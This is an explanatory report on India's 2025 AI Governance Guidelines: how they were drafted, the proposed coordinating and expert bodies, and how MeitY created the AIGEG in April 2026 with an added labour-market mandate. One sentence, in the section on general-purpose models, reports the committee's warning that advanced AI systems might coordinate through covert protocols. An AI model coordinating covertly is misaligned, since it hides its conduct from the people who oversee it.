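# The Oversight Bodies Proposed in India's 2025 AI Governance Guidelines

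## What are the Guidelines, and which oversight bodies do they propose?

The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) are the Indian government's general, non-binding policy document on governing artificial intelligence. A committee led by Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, wrote them, and the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) released them on 5 November 2025. The committee saw no need for a separate AI law at that stage and left enforcement with the regulators and ministries already responsible for it. It recommended two new bodies above these, one to coordinate policy across government and one to provide expert advice. It also recommended a larger role for the AI Safety Institute, which the government had already created.

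Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology (2026) describes MeitY as making and carrying out national policy in its field. MeitY is the "nodal" ministry for AI, the Indian term for the ministry that leads on a subject several ministries share. Ravindran's committee gave it the tasks of promoting AI adoption and, together with the AI Safety Institute and CERT-In, the national computer emergency response team, providing regulatory guidance on AI. MeitY also houses the IndiaAI Mission, the central government's programme for computing power, data, models, skills and safety work, and released the Guidelines under the Mission.

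In 2023 the government set up an advisory group under the Principal Scientific Adviser (PSA). A subcommittee of that group wrote the first draft of the Guidelines. MeitY published the draft in January 2025 and received more than 2,500 submissions. In July 2025 it appointed Ravindran's committee to review the comments and write the final text. MeitY wanted a framework that would promote innovation while mitigating risk, practical guidelines for industry, and principles that regulators could apply in their own domains.

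Ravindran had sat on the earlier subcommittee with two other members: Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, and Sharad Sharma, co-founder of the software-industry group iSPIRT. Other members included Rahul Matthan, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, and Kalika Bali, an adviser to IndiaAI and, according to the Press Information Bureau's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025), a senior researcher at Microsoft Research India. Six of the eleven listed members, including Bali, had a role at MeitY, IndiaAI or the Department of Telecommunications. None represented a regulator such as the central bank, although the plan depends on regulators to enforce it.

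### Legal status and date

A company that ignores the Guidelines breaks no rule unless its conduct also violates an existing law. Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, confirmed this to the upper house of Parliament on 19 December 2025. According to the official account of his answer (Press Information Bureau, *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI*, 2025), he described the Guidelines as principle-based and not prescriptive, and said they rely on existing legislation such as the Information Technology Act and the Digital Personal Data Protection Act.

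He also listed "new oversight bodies" among the statutory mechanisms that the Guidelines do not introduce, although the Guidelines, released six weeks earlier, recommend two new bodies. His answer is accurate only if "statutory" is read strictly, because a statutory body is created and given legal powers by an Act of Parliament, and the committee proposed no such Act. The headline on Prasada's answer is harder to defend, since a document without legal force cannot forbid the deployment of anything. The committee wrote more mildly that risky uses of AI in fields like health and finance "may require additional safeguards". Any prohibition has to come from existing law or from a regulator with the power to impose one.

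The government has since moved away from one of the Guidelines' main premises, that India needs no AI law. On 8 October 2026 Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister responsible for the Guidelines, said it was time for a regulatory framework and promised a consultation paper within a month (The New Indian Express, *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus*, 2026). Two weeks later he told a conference in New Delhi that AI's risks now warrant a law (EconoTimes, *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks*, 2026). The paper was delayed, and on 6 December Hindustan Times reported the ministry's explanation, amid international concern over AI and encryption (*MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*, 2026). The Guidelines of November 2025 therefore remain the framework in place.

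Some accounts from 2026 misdate the release. A government backgrounder of 15 February 2026, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), places it at the AI Impact Summit, the international meeting that India hosted in New Delhi that month. The news agency 

 made a similar slip in October, in IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026), with the phrase "released earlier this year". The Bureau's own press release of 5 November 2025 settles the date. It covers the launch by the PSA, Ajay Kumar Sood, and links to the full text.

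### What the document contains

The Guidelines have four parts. Part 1 sets out seven principles. Part 2, the longest, covers six "pillars": infrastructure (access to data and computing power), capacity building (training for citizens, officials and the police), policy and regulation (the committee's review of existing law for gaps), risk mitigation, accountability, and institutions. The proposals for new bodies come under institutions. Part 3 is an action plan, and Part 4 contains separate lists of practical guidelines for industry and regulators.

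The seven principles, or "sutras" (a Sanskrit word for short maxims), are Trust is the Foundation; People First; Innovation over Restraint; Fairness and Equity; Accountability; Understandable by Design; and Safety, Resilience and Sustainability. The committee took them from the work of a Reserve Bank of India (RBI) committee on AI in finance and adapted them for the whole economy.

The principle of Innovation over Restraint most clearly influences the rest of the text. In Part 4, the committee advises regulators to avoid compliance-heavy requirements, such as licences and mandatory approvals, unless they deem them necessary. It asks companies to obey Indian law, adopt voluntary measures, open a channel for complaints and publish transparency reports on the risk of harm. Companies should share reports containing sensitive or proprietary information confidentially with the relevant regulator.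 They were already required to obey the law, and the other requests are not binding.

The action plan divides its steps into short, medium and long term, without giving dates. The short-term list has eleven items, starting with the creation of the coordinating group and the expert committee. The medium-term steps include common standards, changes to existing laws and a working national database of AI incidents. New laws for emerging risks are left to the long term, so Vaishnaw's announcements of October 2026 mark a considerably faster pace.

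### The bodies and their tasks

The committee based its institutional proposals on what it calls a "whole-of-government" approach, in which ministries, regulators, standards bodies and other public institutions would develop and carry out AI policy together. Their responsibilities can overlap. A bank that uses AI to score loan applicants, for example, has to satisfy the RBI about its lending and also has duties under data protection law, which a different body enforces. According to the Press Information Bureau's February backgrounder, the approach is meant to align strategies and reduce duplication.

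A sectoral regulator oversees one field, as the RBI does for banking, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) for securities markets, and the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) for telecommunications. Under the Guidelines, each would watch for harm from AI in its own field, issue guidance and enforce the rules. The committee used the category loosely. Its summary includes the Competition Commission of India, which covers all sectors, and its later chart of "sectoral regulators and bodies" includes the Indian Council of Medical Research. Ministries also have enforcement duties. In finance, the committee made the Ministry of Finance and the RBI jointly responsible for implementing the framework.

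The Guidelines propose an AI Governance Group (AIGG), a small, permanent inter-agency body that would set India's strategy on AI governance and coordinate policy across ministries, departments and regulators. The committee suggested that the Principal Scientific Adviser (PSA) chair the group, which did not exist in November 2025.

The Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC), also new, would be a small group of specialists appointed by MeitY from fields such as engineering, law, public administration and national security. It would brief the AIGG on new AI capabilities, risks, regulatory gaps and developments abroad.

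The AI Safety Institute (AISI) already existed within the IndiaAI Mission, and the committee wanted it to become the main body guiding the safe development and use of AI in India. It would test AI systems, assess risks, draft standards, and give technical advice to policymakers and industry.

The February backgrounder also wrongly includes the AISI among the new institutions. In the foreword to the Guidelines, MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, wrote that the IndiaAI Mission "has instituted" the institute, and the committee called it "recently established".

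| Task | Body in the Guidelines | Position in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on national AI policy and coordinate it | AI Governance Group (AIGG) | Proposed |
| Advise the group | Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC) | Proposed |
| Test AI systems and draft standards | AI Safety Institute (AISI) | Already in existence |
| Enforce the law | Sectoral regulators and ministries | Already in existence, with their own legal powers |

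The division of roles is less clear in the text than in a table. The committee's chart of institutions, which it labelled "illustrative", lists the AISI as an advisory body, alongside the TPEC, NITI Aayog and the PSA's office. A poor test result from the institute would therefore be advice, and a regulator would still have to decide whether to act on it. Similarly, the AISI would draft standards, while the Bureau of Indian Standards and the Telecommunication Engineering Centre develop the final ones.

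### From AIGG to AIGEG

Five months after the release, MeitY created the coordinating body under a different name, the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG). It used an office memorandum, which is a written executive order and not a law passed by Parliament. The memorandum, MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026), dated 13 April 2026, made the IT minister the chair. The official statement, quoted in Rediff's *India Forms AI Governance Body Led by Ashwini Vaishnaw*, described the group as giving "formal effect" to recommendations in both the Guidelines and the Economic Survey, the government's yearly review of the economy. The group's name includes "Economic" because the Survey had called for an authority that could align the spread of AI with labour market conditions. *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, published by the privacy professionals' association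 IAPP, called the AIGEG India's first formal top-level inter-ministerial body for coordinating AI policy.

MeitY set up the expert committee on the same day and kept its proposed name. The public broadcaster did not report this until 18 April, in News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026). Even then, MeitY was inconsistent about the group's name, and in *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026) it instructed the experts to assist the "AI Governance Group". Both memoranda concern the same coordinating body, which was called AIGG in the November 2025 proposal and has existed as AIGEG since 13 April 2026.

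## Why did the drafters choose a coordinating group over a single AI regulator?

Ravindran's committee believed that India already had regulators able to deal with most harms from AI but lacked a way to coordinate them. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* do not directly compare a coordinating group with a single AI regulator. Readers have to infer the case against a single regulator from the committee's remarks on AI, existing law and state capacity, and from an earlier draft that already proposed coordination.

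### The committee's reasoning

The committee summarizes India's approach as having sectoral regulators govern the applications of AI, not the underlying technology. In one of its examples, a hospital can use AI to read radiology images, but someone could misuse the same software to learn the sex of a foetus and enable sex selection, which is illegal in India. The relevant rule is part of health law, and the committee asked for a review of the prenatal diagnosis statute with such software in mind. A general AI regulator would have to learn that field before it could judge the case.

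The committee gave three reasons for coordinating the regulators: AI cuts across sectors, regulatory capacity is limited, and India has no "nodal regulator for emerging technologies". MeitY leads on AI policy, but it is a ministry and does not lead on every new technology. The three reasons could equally support a single regulator. One authority could follow AI across sectors, and Parliament could create one if none exists.

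Limited capacity can also be a reason to concentrate oversight in one body. The committee found that officials and regulators often lack the technical knowledge to evaluate AI purchases, manage risks or oversee deployment. A country with few specialists might do better to put them in one office than to spread them across the central bank, the securities regulator and a dozen ministries. The committee chose to pool expertise in the AISI and the TPEC but leave regulatory powers dispersed. Under this arrangement, a regulator doesn't need to build its own laboratory, but it still needs staff to investigate complaints.

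The drafting committee favoured coordination mainly because it thought existing law already covered many of the harms AI can cause. An annex to the Guidelines matches seven kinds of harm, from deepfake impersonation to misleading advertisements for AI services, with statutes that Parliament had already passed. MeitY argued the same way in its evidence to Parliament, printed in the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026). The ministry called the Information Technology Act technology-neutral, meaning that it applies to computers running AI as it does to any others. It also cited SEBI, which has made the firms it regulates solely responsible for the output of any AI tool they use, whether they designed it or bought it.

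Court rulings have since supported part of this view. In April 2026 the Bombay and Delhi High Courts acted against deepfakes of the film actors Kartik Aaryan and Allu Arjun, and IAPP read the rulings as a sign that courts were growing more comfortable applying existing law to AI harms. In July, IAPP reported, the Delhi High Court found at a preliminary stage of the news agency ANI's case against OpenAI that the fair-dealing exception covered OpenAI's storage of ANI's works for training. This went further than the committee had expected, as it had doubted that India's narrow copyright exceptions would cover much modern AI training.

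Lawsuits are a poor substitute for supervision, however. In August the Bombay High Court ordered platforms to remove deepfakes of Nitin Gadkari, a government minister, and asked why they had no effective way to deal with clearly abusive material before the victim went to court. Unlike film stars and ministers, most people depicted in deepfakes cannot afford to sue.

The committee concluded from its reading of the law that "a separate law to regulate AI is not needed". It limited this judgement to the present stage and the current assessment of risks, and made it conditional on authorities enforcing existing laws promptly and consistently. It also saw an urgent need to review those laws for gaps. The IT Act, for instance, grants immunity to "intermediaries", a category that covers services carrying other people's content. The committee thought that many AI systems would fall outside this immunity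 because they generate or modify content themselves, and it wanted Parliament to amend the Act to clarify their position.

By July 2026, MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, was saying that existing provisions had been adequate so far but that it was probably time for separate legislation, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). Krishnan did not reject the earlier reasoning, which had always allowed for the risks to change. But anyone who still prefers coordination to a regulator can no longer base the argument on the absence of a law.

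### The January 2025 draft

The government had wavered over whether to regulate AI before Ravindran's committee existed. In April 2023 it told Parliament that it was not considering a law on AI, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, recounts. At about the same time, MeitY published a blueprint for a Digital India Act, a planned new framework for digital law, which mentioned regulating high-risk AI systems. In March 2024 the government issued an advisory that told companies, with immediate effect, to obtain its permission before deploying certain AI models in India. It withdrew the advisory after sharp criticism.

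The drafting subcommittee had started work on 9 November 2023 and was still drafting during this episode. Its parent group had the task of developing an "AI for India-Specific Regulatory Framework", according to IndiaAI, the Mission's website, and that wording did not rule out a regulator. MeitY published the subcommittee's draft on 6 January 2025. It first invited comments until 27 January, according to Storyboard18's *MeitY releases AI governance guidelines report*. It later extended the deadline to 27 February, the date given in USISPF's *Brifer on MeitYs Report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), from a US-India business forum.

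In the draft, the subcommittee objected mainly to fragmented regulation. Regulators working in silos created inefficiencies and left gaps where risks crossed sectors, according to the legal summary in Mondaq's *Report on AI Governance Guidelines*. The subcommittee accepted that specialised sectors need their own regulators but also wanted a more holistic approach, the film-industry site Creative First noted.

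Its first recommendation was an "Inter-Ministerial AI Coordination Committee or Governance Group", a permanent body led by the PSA and MeitY. It would bring the main regulators and departments together and draw up a common roadmap. It would also include people from outside government, including experts from industry and academia. The second recommendation was a Technical Secretariat within MeitY to advise the coordinating committee, pool expertise from several disciplines, map India's AI ecosystem, assess risks, develop standards and run a database of AI incidents.

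| Feature | Draft of January 2025 | Final text of November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating body | Inter-Ministerial AI Coordination Committee or Governance Group | AI Governance Group (AIGG) |
| Leadership | PSA and MeitY | PSA as suggested chair |
| Membership | Officials, with experts from industry and academia | Ministries, regulators and government advisory bodies |
| Technical support | Technical Secretariat within MeitY | TPEC for advice, AISI for testing and draft standards |
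| AI incidents database | Run by the secretariat | National database with no named operator |
| Changes to the law | AI provisions in the planned Digital India Act | Amendments to existing laws, including the IT Act |

Ravindran's committee moved outside experts from the main decision-making body to an advisory role on the TPEC.

The committee also split up the Technical Secretariat's role, giving its advisory work to the TPEC and most of its technical work to the AISI. The AISI is not among the draft's six recommendations in Mondaq's summary, but the government had created it by the time Ravindran's committee wrote, which probably explains much of the change. The committee kept a small part of the old plan, proposing that a "dedicated secretariat" support the AISI's research and drafting.

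It is harder to tell how much the public influenced these changes, because the Guidelines do not link any revision to a particular submission. Some published responses favoured coordination. The Internet Governance Project's *India's Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (2025) called the inter-ministerial committee a good approach in principle, because it would help authorities reach a common understanding of cross-cutting issues. The Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organisation, called the draft "a welcome step". The central choice, a coordinating body with no new regulator, did not change after the consultation.

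### The case for a statutory regulator

TRAI, the telecom regulator, made a rival proposal for an Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority of India. MeitY told the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology that the authority would sit under TRAI, oversee the digitisation, sharing and sale of data, and issue rules or guidelines on data ethics. This remit concerned data more than AI models, and an authority inside the telecom regulator would have struggled to justify authority over banks and hospitals. Ravindran's committee suggested including TRAI in the coordinating group as one of several regulators.

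The most obvious advantage of a statutory regulator is legal power. Parliament can authorise it to demand documents, issue orders and impose fines, while a coordinating group has to persuade its members to use their own powers. In *India's New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing*, Amber Sinha (2025), a contributing editor at the website Tech Policy Press, criticised the final plan for focusing largely on industry self-regulation and questioned whether it counted as regulatory at all. An earlier Tech Policy Press article on the draft, *India's AI Governance Guidelines Report*, called for legal recognition of AI harms and remedies against them, and said the subcommittee was unclear on whether it wanted a statute like the European Union's AI Act. These are demands for enforceable duties, and creating a new regulator is only one way to meet them.

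According to the committee, the necessary powers already exist. Under the data protection law, for example, fines can reach 2.5 billion rupees. The committee also expected some voluntary measures to become mandatory as the industry matured, with sectoral regulators enforcing them. This works best where a strong regulator already covers the field, and recruitment has no counterpart to the RBI. For discrimination by a hiring tool, the committee listed four statutes, on disability, transgender people, wages, and caste and tribe. These would offer little help to an applicant whom the tool rejected because of age or religion. The committee called its list illustrative, but the example shows that existing law can address a type of harm without protecting many of the people who suffer it.

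A regulator might also keep more distance from the ministries. MeitY both promotes AI and gives regulatory guidance on it. Through the IndiaAI Mission, it also supports four start-ups building Indian models, and 60% of that support is equity. This financial stake gives MeitY a reason to treat them leniently. The committee provided a partial safeguard by suggesting the PSA as chair and including regulators with their own legal mandates. MeitY weakened that safeguard in April 2026 when it made its own minister the chair.

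A statute would not guarantee independence either. The Tech Policy Press article pointed out that the final data protection law had significantly diluted the powers of the Data Protection Board, the body meant to enforce it. A regulator's independence would depend largely on who appoints its members and who controls its budget, which Parliament would decide.

General-purpose models are the most difficult case for the committee's approach because they belong to no sector. A chatbot may answer questions about medicine, investments and schoolwork on the same day. Under SEBI's rule, a stockbroker that buys an AI tool is responsible to SEBI for the output, but the rule does not cover the company that built the underlying model. If the same faulty model serves brokers, hospitals and schools, each authority sees the damage in its own field, and none is clearly responsible for getting the developer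 to fix it. The committee listed loss of control over AI systems among the main risks and warned that advanced systems might coordinate through covert protocols. It is hard to say which sectoral regulator should watch for such coordination.

In the committee's plan, the task falls to MeitY as lead ministry, with the AIGG reviewing gaps and an amended IT Act defining who is liable. The amendment is the weak point. In mid-2026 the opposition politician Manish Tewari asked in Parliament whether generative AI systems and chatbots count as intermediaries. Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, answered that it depends on the service, the functions of the system and the applicable provisions, as IAPP reported. That may be legally correct, but a developer could not plan by it. The coordinating group had apparently taken up the problem by then. *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan,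 2026) reported on 29 April, sixteen days after MeitY created the AIGEG, that the group was set to advocate a unified legal framework for AI companies, including developers of large language models.

### The case against one

The committee's preference for sectoral enforcement suggests that it was worried about duplication. Financial firms already answer to the RBI and SEBI for their technology, and the RBI's committee on AI recommended board-approved AI policies and a tiered system for reporting AI failures. Under a general AI regulator, a bank might have to report the same failure twice and could receive conflicting instructions. Parliament could avoid most of this by making a new body responsible only for developers of general-purpose models and leaving banks, hospitals and other users of AI to their present regulators. The new body and the existing regulators would still need a forum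 for settling disputes, so even this arrangement would require a coordinating group.

A stronger objection to a single regulator is that it could take too long to set up. India's data protection law is an example. Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023, but the government had not formed the Data Protection Board by early 2025, and the Act still needed rules to bring it into force when Ravindran's committee wrote its report. As late as August 2026, IAPP described the provisions on children's data as moving towards implementation. An AI regulator created the same way might not have started work until the technology had changed several times. MeitY made a similar point about rules in general when it told the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology that AI develops faster than regulation, which leaves guidance outdated or insufficient.

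By contrast, MeitY set up the AIGEG by written order in only five months. This comparison slightly overstates how much faster coordination was. Counting from November 2023, when the subcommittee began its work, India took 29 months to get a coordinating group with no enforcement powers of its own. Most of that time went on drafting and consultation, which a bill would also have needed.

The third objection is cost, especially to young firms. The committee preferred voluntary measures because it did not want to burden the industry at a "nascent stage", and the industry's reaction to the March 2024 advisory shows how unwelcome a permission requirement can be. Yet the government issued that advisory without an AI regulator or an AI law. The rule itself threatened start-ups, and an Act that defined which models need approval, and on what grounds, could have protected them from a sudden demand.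 Fragmented regulation also costs firms money. A small company that sells the same product to banks, insurers and hospitals has to follow several sets of rules, and may find one regulator cheaper to deal with. To address this, the committee proposed a master circular, a single official document listing the regulations that apply to AI.

Japan and the United Kingdom also began with coordination and existing authorities. According to the committee's survey of other countries' positions in 2025, Britain relies on its sectoral regulators to apply shared principles, including safety, fairness and the ability to contest a decision. Japan passed a law in May 2025 that promotes AI, sets up an AI Strategy Center and relies on non-binding guidelines. India's plan resembles Britain's in its enforcement and Japan's in its central body, but Japan's body is established by statute, while India's rests on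 a ministry's order. Japan's law also shows that a country can legislate on AI without creating an AI regulator.

India's planned law could take a similar course. In August 2026 IAPP noted that its form, scope and relationship with existing legislation were still open. Parliament's committee had recommended in March that the government explore a comprehensive law against the misuse of AI, and PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary* lists no new regulator among the committee's recommendations. Such a law could strengthen the sectoral regulators, give the AIGEG a statutory basis, or create the single authority that the 2025 guidelines did not propose.

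## What is the coordinating group meant to do, and how did it change when it was set up?

Ravindran's committee wanted the AI Governance Group (AIGG) to be a permanent, "small and effective decision-making body" with a broad mandate over AI policy. The AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG), which MeitY created in April 2026, has all five functions the committee proposed but none of the regulators it suggested as members. AIGEG must also work out how fast AI should spread, given how it may affect Indian jobs, an economic task the committee never mentioned.

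### The five proposed functions

The committee lists coordination first among the group's tasks. The group would align the policies of ministries, departments and regulators, and oversee issues that cross sectors. The planned AI incidents database would need such coordination. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* describes it as a national system that could query smaller databases, some of them run by sectoral regulators. A search across them works only if the central bank and a health authority record incidents in the same format, and neither can impose a format on the other. The committee did not assign anyone to set a common format, but a coordinating group would be the natural body to do it.

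The group would also review existing mechanisms and issue guidelines to hold companies accountable under Indian law. In particular, the committee asked the AIGG, with support from the Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC), to examine the rules on content authentication because of deepfakes. Content authentication means establishing whether AI produced or altered a piece of content. Developers can add a watermark or another identifier to AI output, but malicious users can get around such safeguards, and tools that trace content to its origin can threaten privacy. The committee wrote in one passage that the AIGG would follow this review with recommendations to agencies such as MeitY, but in another that it would issue the guidelines itself.

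The vaguest of the group's five functions is to oversee "national initiatives" on AI governance in both the public and private sectors. One such initiative is the voluntary commitments that the committee hoped companies would adopt. Under the plan, the AI Safety Institute (AISI) would send the group risk assessments and updates on industry compliance. The group could use these to check whether companies were keeping their commitments and, if most were not, to recommend binding rules.

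The committee also wanted the group to promote responsible innovation and the beneficial use of AI in key sectors. One tool for this is the regulatory sandbox, which lets a company test a new product on a limited scale with some legal immunity. In return, the committee expected published details of what was tested, the safeguards applied and the risks observed. For a diagnostic tool that uses patient records, health and data protection authorities would both need to agree on the immunity, and the AIGG could bring them together.

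The AIGG's last function is to study emerging risks, regulatory gaps and the need for legal amendments. The committee named it as a suitable body to review several open questions, including how the data protection law applies to AI training. Under purpose limitation, an organisation that collects personal data for one purpose should not freely use it for another, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot list every purpose in advance. The committee asked whether this principle is compatible with how modern AI works, and how far the law's exemptions allow developers to train on publicly available personal data. The AIGG could recommend amending the law, but Parliament would have to pass the amendment.

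None of these functions gives the group power over companies, so it would depend on ministries and regulators to carry out its policy. Its membership therefore matters, because a regulator that helped make a decision is more likely to act on it than one that was only told about it.

### Who was meant to sit on it, and who does

The committee's suggested list named fourteen institutions, which is long for a small body, and ended its examples of sectoral regulators with "etc." The committee called the list illustrative and open to periodic review, so MeitY was free to change it. MeitY's memorandum of 13 April 2026, which IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw approved, lists ten members by office rather than by name.

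| | AIGG as proposed in November 2025 | AIGEG as created in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Principal Scientific Adviser (PSA) | Minister of Electronics and IT |
| Vice chair | None suggested | Minister of State for Electronics and IT |
| Convener | None suggested | Secretary, MeitY |
| Science and telecom | Department of Science and Technology; Department of Telecommunications | Secretaries of the same two departments |
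| Advisory bodies | NITI Aayog; Office of the PSA | Chief executive of NITI Aayog; PSA as an ordinary member |
| Home and foreign affairs | Ministry of Home Affairs; Ministry of External Affairs | None |
| Economic policy | None suggested | Chief Economic Adviser; Secretary, Department of Economic Affairs |
| National security | No separate body | Representative of the National Security Council Secretariat |
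| Regulators and similar bodies | TRAI, Competition Commission, Data Protection Board, RBI, SEBI, Indian Council of Medical Research, University Grants Commission | None |

Only five of the fourteen proposed institutions kept a place in the group: MeitY, the departments for science and telecommunications, NITI Aayog and the PSA's office. MeitY appears to have changed the list late. The Mainstream's *India to establish AI governance and ethics bodies by December*, an undated article from before the group existed, still listed the home and external affairs ministries and top regulators as planned members.

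Vaishnaw has some advantages over the PSA as chair. As a Cabinet member, he can deal with other ministers as an equal and take a dispute to the Prime Minister. He also heads the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting, as IAPP noted, which is useful for a group that has to deal with deepfakes. But he also runs the railways, one of the largest organisations in the country, which leaves him less time for the group.

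The new membership also concentrates influence in two ministries. MeitY has three of the ten seats, including the chair, the vice chair and the convener, who would normally prepare the meetings. If the minister is absent, his junior minister takes over. The finance ministry has two seats, held by the Chief Economic Adviser and the Department of Economic Affairs. A scientific adviser without a ministry would have had less power to force a decision, but also less departmental interest in the result.

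The absence of the Ministry of External Affairs is hard to explain. The committee gave that ministry responsibility for India's AI diplomacy and expected the TPEC to brief the coordinating group on the same subject. The Ministry of Home Affairs has a role in policing, and the committee wanted police and prosecutors to get better at investigating crimes committed with AI. The National Security Council Secretariat can contribute on cyberattacks and foreign disinformation, but it does not investigate fraud or run police training.

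MeitY's memorandum sets no meeting schedule, quorum or budget for the group. It does not require the group to publish its decisions, and it includes no procedure for handling disagreements between ministries. The group has no end date, but MeitY could change its membership or abolish it with another memorandum.

### Nine terms of reference

The first five of the AIGEG's nine terms of reference repeat the committee's five functions almost word for word. Another, to develop and oversee "India's position and strategy" on AI governance, repeats the purpose the committee gave for proposing the AIGG. MeitY did not mention content authentication or data protection, but both fit within these broad terms.

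The remaining three are new:

- Work with industry and others on a roadmap for deploying AI over the next decade. It should cover which kinds of job AI will affect, where the effects will be concentrated, and how far AI will automate work or augment it, meaning help people do it.
- Sort uses of AI into categories such as "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", according to how ready the country is for them.
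- Assess the effects of AI on the labour market in advance, and prepare plans to limit the damage and help workers move to other jobs.

The group's name contains the word "Economic" in both the memorandum and a government page, NeGD's *Government Constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)*, but some websites get it wrong. GetMarks' *MeitY Constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group*, a page for civil service exam candidates, has the correct name in its title but expands the abbreviation as "Governance and Ethics Group". The Mainstream made a similar mistake with the TPEC, which it called the Technology Policy and Ethics Committee. The error in the group's name suggests that it has a mandate on ethics, which none of its nine terms mentions.

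### The Economic Survey's argument

MeitY took the three new tasks from *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, a chapter of the Economic Survey 2025-26, published in January 2026. Chief Economic Adviser V. Anantha Nageswaran, whose office prepares the Survey, now has a seat on the group.

The Survey starts from the incentives of individual firms. AI raises the productivity of capital relative to labour, so a company gains more than before by spending an extra rupee on software instead of wages. This gives companies a reason to replace staff, especially in white-collar services, where many of the tasks exposed to AI add little value. The saving may be sensible for one company, but if thousands replace staff at once in a country with a very large workforce, people may lose jobs faster than the economy can create new ones.

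Waiting is also risky, because companies that put off AI to protect jobs could get stuck at low productivity. The economists therefore assumed that India would adopt AI and asked how to pace its spread so that the technology helps workers more than it replaces them.

They had little direct evidence of harm. They cited research from Yale's Budget Lab that found no discernible disruption of the American labour market as a whole, and a study in which most Danish workers benefited from AI. They also built a statistical model of American employment from March 2016 to July 2025, covering non-supervisory staff in professional, business and information services, a group highly exposed to generative AI. The model related employment to wages, output, prices and interest rates, and allowed the relationship with output to change after December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release.

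In a simplified version of the model, output affects employment by an amount *c* before that date and by *c* + *d* afterwards. If *d* is negative, economic growth brings fewer additional jobs than it used to. The economists' long-run estimate of *d* for the exposed services was −0.938, with a standard error of 0.154, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The estimate for the rest of the private sector was close to zero. Jobs in the exposed services had become less responsive to growth, but employment there did not collapse, and the model associated the later period with a higher starting level.

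The economists called this a test for structural change and did not claim that AI was the cause. They were right to be cautious, because a variable that switches on in December 2022 picks up everything that changed for office employers around that time, including the end of the hiring boom that followed the pandemic. The comparison with other sectors helps to rule out shocks that hit the whole economy, but not those specific to office work. The data are also American, and India has far more informal workers. The model supports monitoring the labour market, but the AIGEG cannot use it to decide how fast a call centre in Pune should automate.

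Nageswaran has kept to this middle position. In February 2026, he told the AI Impact Summit that countries had to commit to aligning technology with mass employability, and that this would not happen "by drift", according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Adoption Requires Commitment, Won't 'Just Happen By Drift'* (2026). In June, he said AI would affect jobs more deeply and widely than earlier technologies because it affects cognitive and skill-based work at the same time. The Tribune's *AI can be more disruptive* reported that he also thought the debate was based more on fear than on facts.

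### A separate council that became part of the group

The Survey proposed that a second body, an AI Economic Council "separate from the Governance Council", do this work instead of the AIGG, though it praised MeitY's planned group as a strong foundation for light, risk-weighted regulation. Business Standard (2026) reported that the economic council's role would extend beyond technology to ethical and social concerns. One of its most urgent tasks would be to calibrate the pace of AI adoption.

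The economists gave the council five principles. AI should serve human welfare, and every major deployment should have a credible path to net social and economic benefit. Policy should take account of India's labour market from the start. Adoption should follow the readiness of institutions and skills, an idea they called "Sequencing over Speed". Skills policy should have the same standing as technology policy. And the government should set strict limits on surveillance, worker monitoring, algorithmic discrimination and opaque decisions.

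MeitY merged the two bodies. The official statement in Rediff credits both the Survey and the Guidelines, but the Survey's main institutional recommendation was a separate council. MeitY kept the roadmap, the sorting scheme and the advance assessment of effects on jobs, sometimes in nearly the same words. It left out the test of net benefit and the strict ethical limits. The Survey listed four features of the Indian labour market that policy should reflect: high informality, mixed skills, regional differences and limited safety nets. The memorandum includes the first three but omits safety nets, which largely determine how badly a worker suffers when a job disappears. Safety nets cost money, and the AIGEG has no budget for them.

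Having one body makes sense because two councils with overlapping members could have given contradictory advice, with one promoting a product and the other asking companies to wait. In a single group, officials who want faster adoption have to argue with those who worry about employment before the government takes a position.

Merging the two bodies can also hide disagreement over whether to defer a use of AI. The economists designed the council to be able to defer uses, and it would have done so publicly, alongside a separate body with a different mandate. In the AIGEG, the same members have to promote AI in key sectors and decide which uses to defer, under a chair whose ministry leads the promotion. The group has no duty to publish its deliberations, so outsiders may never learn of any objection by the Chief Economic Adviser.

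### Sorting AI uses into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer"

The memorandum has four criteria for sorting particular uses of AI: the availability of data, skills and legal frameworks, and the "capacity for labour adjustment", meaning the ability of displaced workers to find or train for other work. Applying the criteria to uses rather than models fits the Guidelines' focus on applications.

A hypothetical bank employs 2,000 people to answer customers' calls and wants an AI voice system to take over half the work.

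| Criterion | Situation at the hypothetical bank | Ready? |
|---|---|---|
| Data availability | Many recorded calls in Hindi and English, few in smaller languages | Partly |
| Skills | Engineers can run the system, but few employees can check its answers in several languages | Partly |
| Legal frameworks | The bank already answers to the RBI for its treatment of customers | Yes |
| Capacity for labour adjustment | About 1,000 jobs at risk in two cities, with no retraining programme | No |

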